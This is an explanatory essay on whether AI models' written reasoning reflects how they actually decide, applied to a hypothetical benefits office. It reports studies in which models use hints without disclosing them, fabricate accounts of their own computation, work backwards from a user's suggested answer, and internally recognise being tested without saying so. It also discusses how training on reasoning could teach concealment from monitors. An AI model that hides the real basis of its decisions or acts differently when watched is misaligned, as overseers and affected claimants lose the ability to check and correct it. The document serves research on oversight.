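### When written reasoning is idle

No single score can describe how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects the way it decides. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers truncated models' reasoning, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and notes that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the influence of the written reasoning to the task's difficulty. This makes sense, since a model gains little from writing out steps that it can do without writing.

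The later steps in a model's reasoning may add nothing even when the earlier ones matter. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looked for the point after which further steps had no useful effect on the answer. For school maths problems, that point came at about the fifth of six steps. For a bracket-matching task, it came between the ninth and eleventh of 12 steps. On a set of logic puzzles, the later steps of one model from Google's Gemma family interfered with an answer it had already worked out correctly.

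Comparing £18,000 with £16,000 is very easy, so a current model's paragraph about the savings limit probably doesn't affect its decision most of the time. This need not worry the claimant if the model resembles Model B. A model is more likely to need written steps for a long file with several accounts and changing balances.

Models seem able to do a growing range of tasks without written steps. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cited an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Offices that rely on reading a model's reasoning may therefore learn less from it as models improve.

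Reasoning can also fail to correct a fault that a model already has. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources of information, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3 32B. The models gave sources credit for sounding methodical, but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. All four did this whether written reasoning was switched on or off. A benefits model with this fault might accept a neatly presented bank statement whose figures don't add up, and never mention the problem in its reasoning.

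### Hints that models use but do not mention

The best-known evidence against models' stated reasons comes from experiments with hints. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples, and in some cases reordered the answer options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose (A) and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

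Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, and for some kinds of hint the rate was below 20%.

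Reasoning models may nevertheless be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* describes a study that found DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though the study tested only hints about the user's opinion.

The experiments show that the models left something out when they wrote their reasons, but those they gave may still have affected their decisions. Similarly, students who had learned "ocean–moon" didn't mention the pair when they explained why they had named Tide, but the brand's fame may still have influenced them.

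A hint may even affect a model's answer through the reasons it writes. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on research at Anthropic, describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down. The user had suggested the answer 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and that five times 0.8 is 4. The researchers, who could partly trace the model's internal processing, found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8 instead of calculating the cosine.

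In that example, the written 0.8 probably did help produce the final 4. A tester who changed it to 0.6 might well have got a different answer. So a rationale can affect a decision and still hide the decision's real basis.

In a benefits office, a model's stated reason could easily affect its decision while hiding another cause. Suppose a claimant's postcode makes the model more likely to write that her account of when her partner moved out was "not credible because of inconsistencies", and this sentence then leads it to refuse her claim. If a tester deletes the sentence, the decision changes, so the stated reason passes the test of influence. But the refusal letter never mentions her postcode, and nobody will discover its effect without giving the model the same file with a different postcode.

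Nobody may therefore assume, without testing, that a model's stated reasons are the basis for its decision. A tester has to measure how much the text of those reasons influences the decision, and also vary other facts that might have shaped the text.

### Making a model commit to the evidence first

Some setups make it harder for an irrelevant detail to change a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied models that judge other programs' work, which is now a common way of evaluating AI. Five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program, then swapped the labels to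 see what changed.

They compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt also told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, the judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, without giving a verdict. It then had to score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change.

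The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts when the researchers first gave them false labels and then revealed the true ones.

| Judge | Verdict and explanation | With criteria | Notes fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

A list of criteria made almost no difference here, possibly because the printed instructions for this procedure still put the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have written little about the criteria before it decided. A checklist can also give a model more ways to justify a preference it already has. When the researchers padded one summary with extra words, judges that used criteria were more likely to move towards the padded summary than judges with no special procedure.

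Fixing the notes first worked much better, but it isn't clear exactly why. When the judges saw no labels, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under this procedure and almost never under the first. Calling near-identical summaries equal is sensible, but it left the judges with fewer preferences to revise. The labels were still visible in the instructions, so they could have influenced the notes. Tapwal and colleagues did not alter the notes to see whether the verdict would change, nor did they report margins of error. They describe resistance to irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

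A benefits office could similarly have one model record the claimant's savings, address history and other relevant facts, with a reference for each, and pass only these notes to a second model for the decision. If the notes omit her postcode, the second model cannot use it directly, though the postcode might still affect what the first model records.

### Reports on how a model decided

Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates the size of the answer, the other computes its last digit, 5, and the model combines the results to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

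The description justifies the answer 95 but gives a false account of how the model reached it. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way during training. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that, in the same research, the model described using a calculator when it had only guessed.

These are individual cases from a model released in 2024. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested reports more systematically, with a method much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers picked five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each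 feature. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights.

After this training, the models made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the models stated how much weight they gave each feature. The table shows the correlation between the stated and actual weights. "Trained to report" means the researchers had also trained the model on correct statements of the weights for other characters.

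| Weights the model had to report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, trained to report | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, trained to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights learned from examples | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The models could not have got these results from common sense, because the weights were random and a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Versions of the models without the first round of training reported weights that barely correlated with the actual ones (0.10 and −0.01). The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never saw those choices in the conversation where they reported the weights.

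Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have given it a separate tendency to describe itself that way. A claimant mainly needs the report to be accurate, however the model produced it. But if the two tendencies are separate, later training could change how a model decides without changing its reports, so an office would have to retest the reports after every update.

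The correlations for the trained models are not far below the correlation of about 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite from Morris and colleagues' work on people, though the tasks differed too much for a strict comparison. The results are some evidence that a model's reports about itself are not always invented. But they concern five numerical features that the researchers had named in advance, and a model might do much worse at reporting an influence that nobody had asked it about.

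An office might also ask a model to explain a decision that a clerk made. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that present evidence does not justify trusting such explanations. Wang distinguishes predicting what people will choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining why they made it. A program that predicts choices from correlations, paired with another that writes fluent rationales, could do the first two without the third. Results that this pair could also produce are therefore not evidence that a model has explained a decision.

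For example, a model might correctly predict that a clerk will refuse an applicant and write a good letter attributing the refusal to inconsistencies in her account. To show that the model had explained the refusal, a tester would need a case where two explanations predict different results, such as a file with the same inconsistencies but a different accent on the recorded interview. Wang discusses models' explanations of human decisions, but the same standard suits models' explanations of their own decisions.

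### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers have recently begun to translate a model's internal numbers into English, without relying on what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of a set of numbers from inside the model, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original numbers, so the description has to carry information about them.

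The researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this, and they confirmed these cases by other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the work, reports that the decoded text indicated a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark.

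A tool like this could show an office what a letter leaves out. If the decoded text kept referring to a claimant's neighbourhood just before a refusal, someone should look into it, whatever reason the letter gave.

But the decoded text is itself a rationale written by a language model, so it needs checking too. Training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction, whether or not it is true. According to the same blog post, the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network they come from. Even a true description, like the result of a probe, shows only that the information was present. The office would still have to change the postcode, in the file or in the model's internal state, to find out whether it affected the verdict.

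According to Lindsey's update, by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text were already the basis of monitors for models in use, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

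### Training models to give faithful rationales

Plunkett and colleagues' results suggest that training can improve a model's reports on its past decisions. Training a model to write faithful reasons *before* it decides is harder. A developer can't just show the model examples of correct explanations, because the correct explanation depends on how that particular model behaves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this behaviour changes during training, so there can be no fixed set of correct explanations. It also found that models trained on examples struggled to state the factors they had correctly identified as influential.

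*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gets around this by checking the reasoning against the model's behaviour. The model answers a question twice, once with a hint and once without. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning the first model gave with the hint and predicts its answer without the hint. A correct prediction counts in favour of the reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the hint affected it, and training makes it more likely to reason that way.

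For hints, they calculated the score by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then taking the square root. A simulator that detected half of the influenced answers and cleared 98% of the others would score 70%. If a model always wrote "the hint influenced me", the simulator would detect every influenced answer but clear none of the others, and the score would be zero.

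Training improved this score by about 35 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it. Hase and Potts got good results on questions about law and ethics as well as on general knowledge and logic.

But the improvement was narrow. When the second question differed in more ordinary ways, such as asking about a different gas or turning "most" into "least", training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 points. The improvement also failed to carry over to hints *against* an answer, so a model that had learned to mention that a professor favoured an answer did not reliably mention that a professor had rejected one. An office that trains a model to disclose the effect of postcodes therefore can't assume that it will also disclose the effect of surnames.

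Training of this sort carries some risk. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because the models might learn to conceal things. The risk seems greatest when the reward depends on how the reasoning looks. If developers penalised every mention of a postcode, a model could stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them in its decisions. Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, so the model gains less by hiding an influence. But the reward covers only the changes that developers think to test.

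In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a more general approach, which is to train a separate model to answer overseers' questions about an AI system, including whether the system's reasoning is "load-bearing" or a later rationalisation. The separate model would be trained on the results of a great many experiments on that system and would produce evidence for its answers. This was still a research plan in July 2026.

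Even if the method worked perfectly, it would make rationales faithful without improving decisions. Hase and Potts say that their method takes no position on what a model *should* rely on, so a model that deferred to professors before training may still defer to them afterwards and state this in its rationale. If an office trained the postcode-dependent model this way, its letter to a claimant might truthfully state that the office had refused her partly because of where she lives. That would give her excellent grounds for an appeal, which a letter citing only her savings would not.
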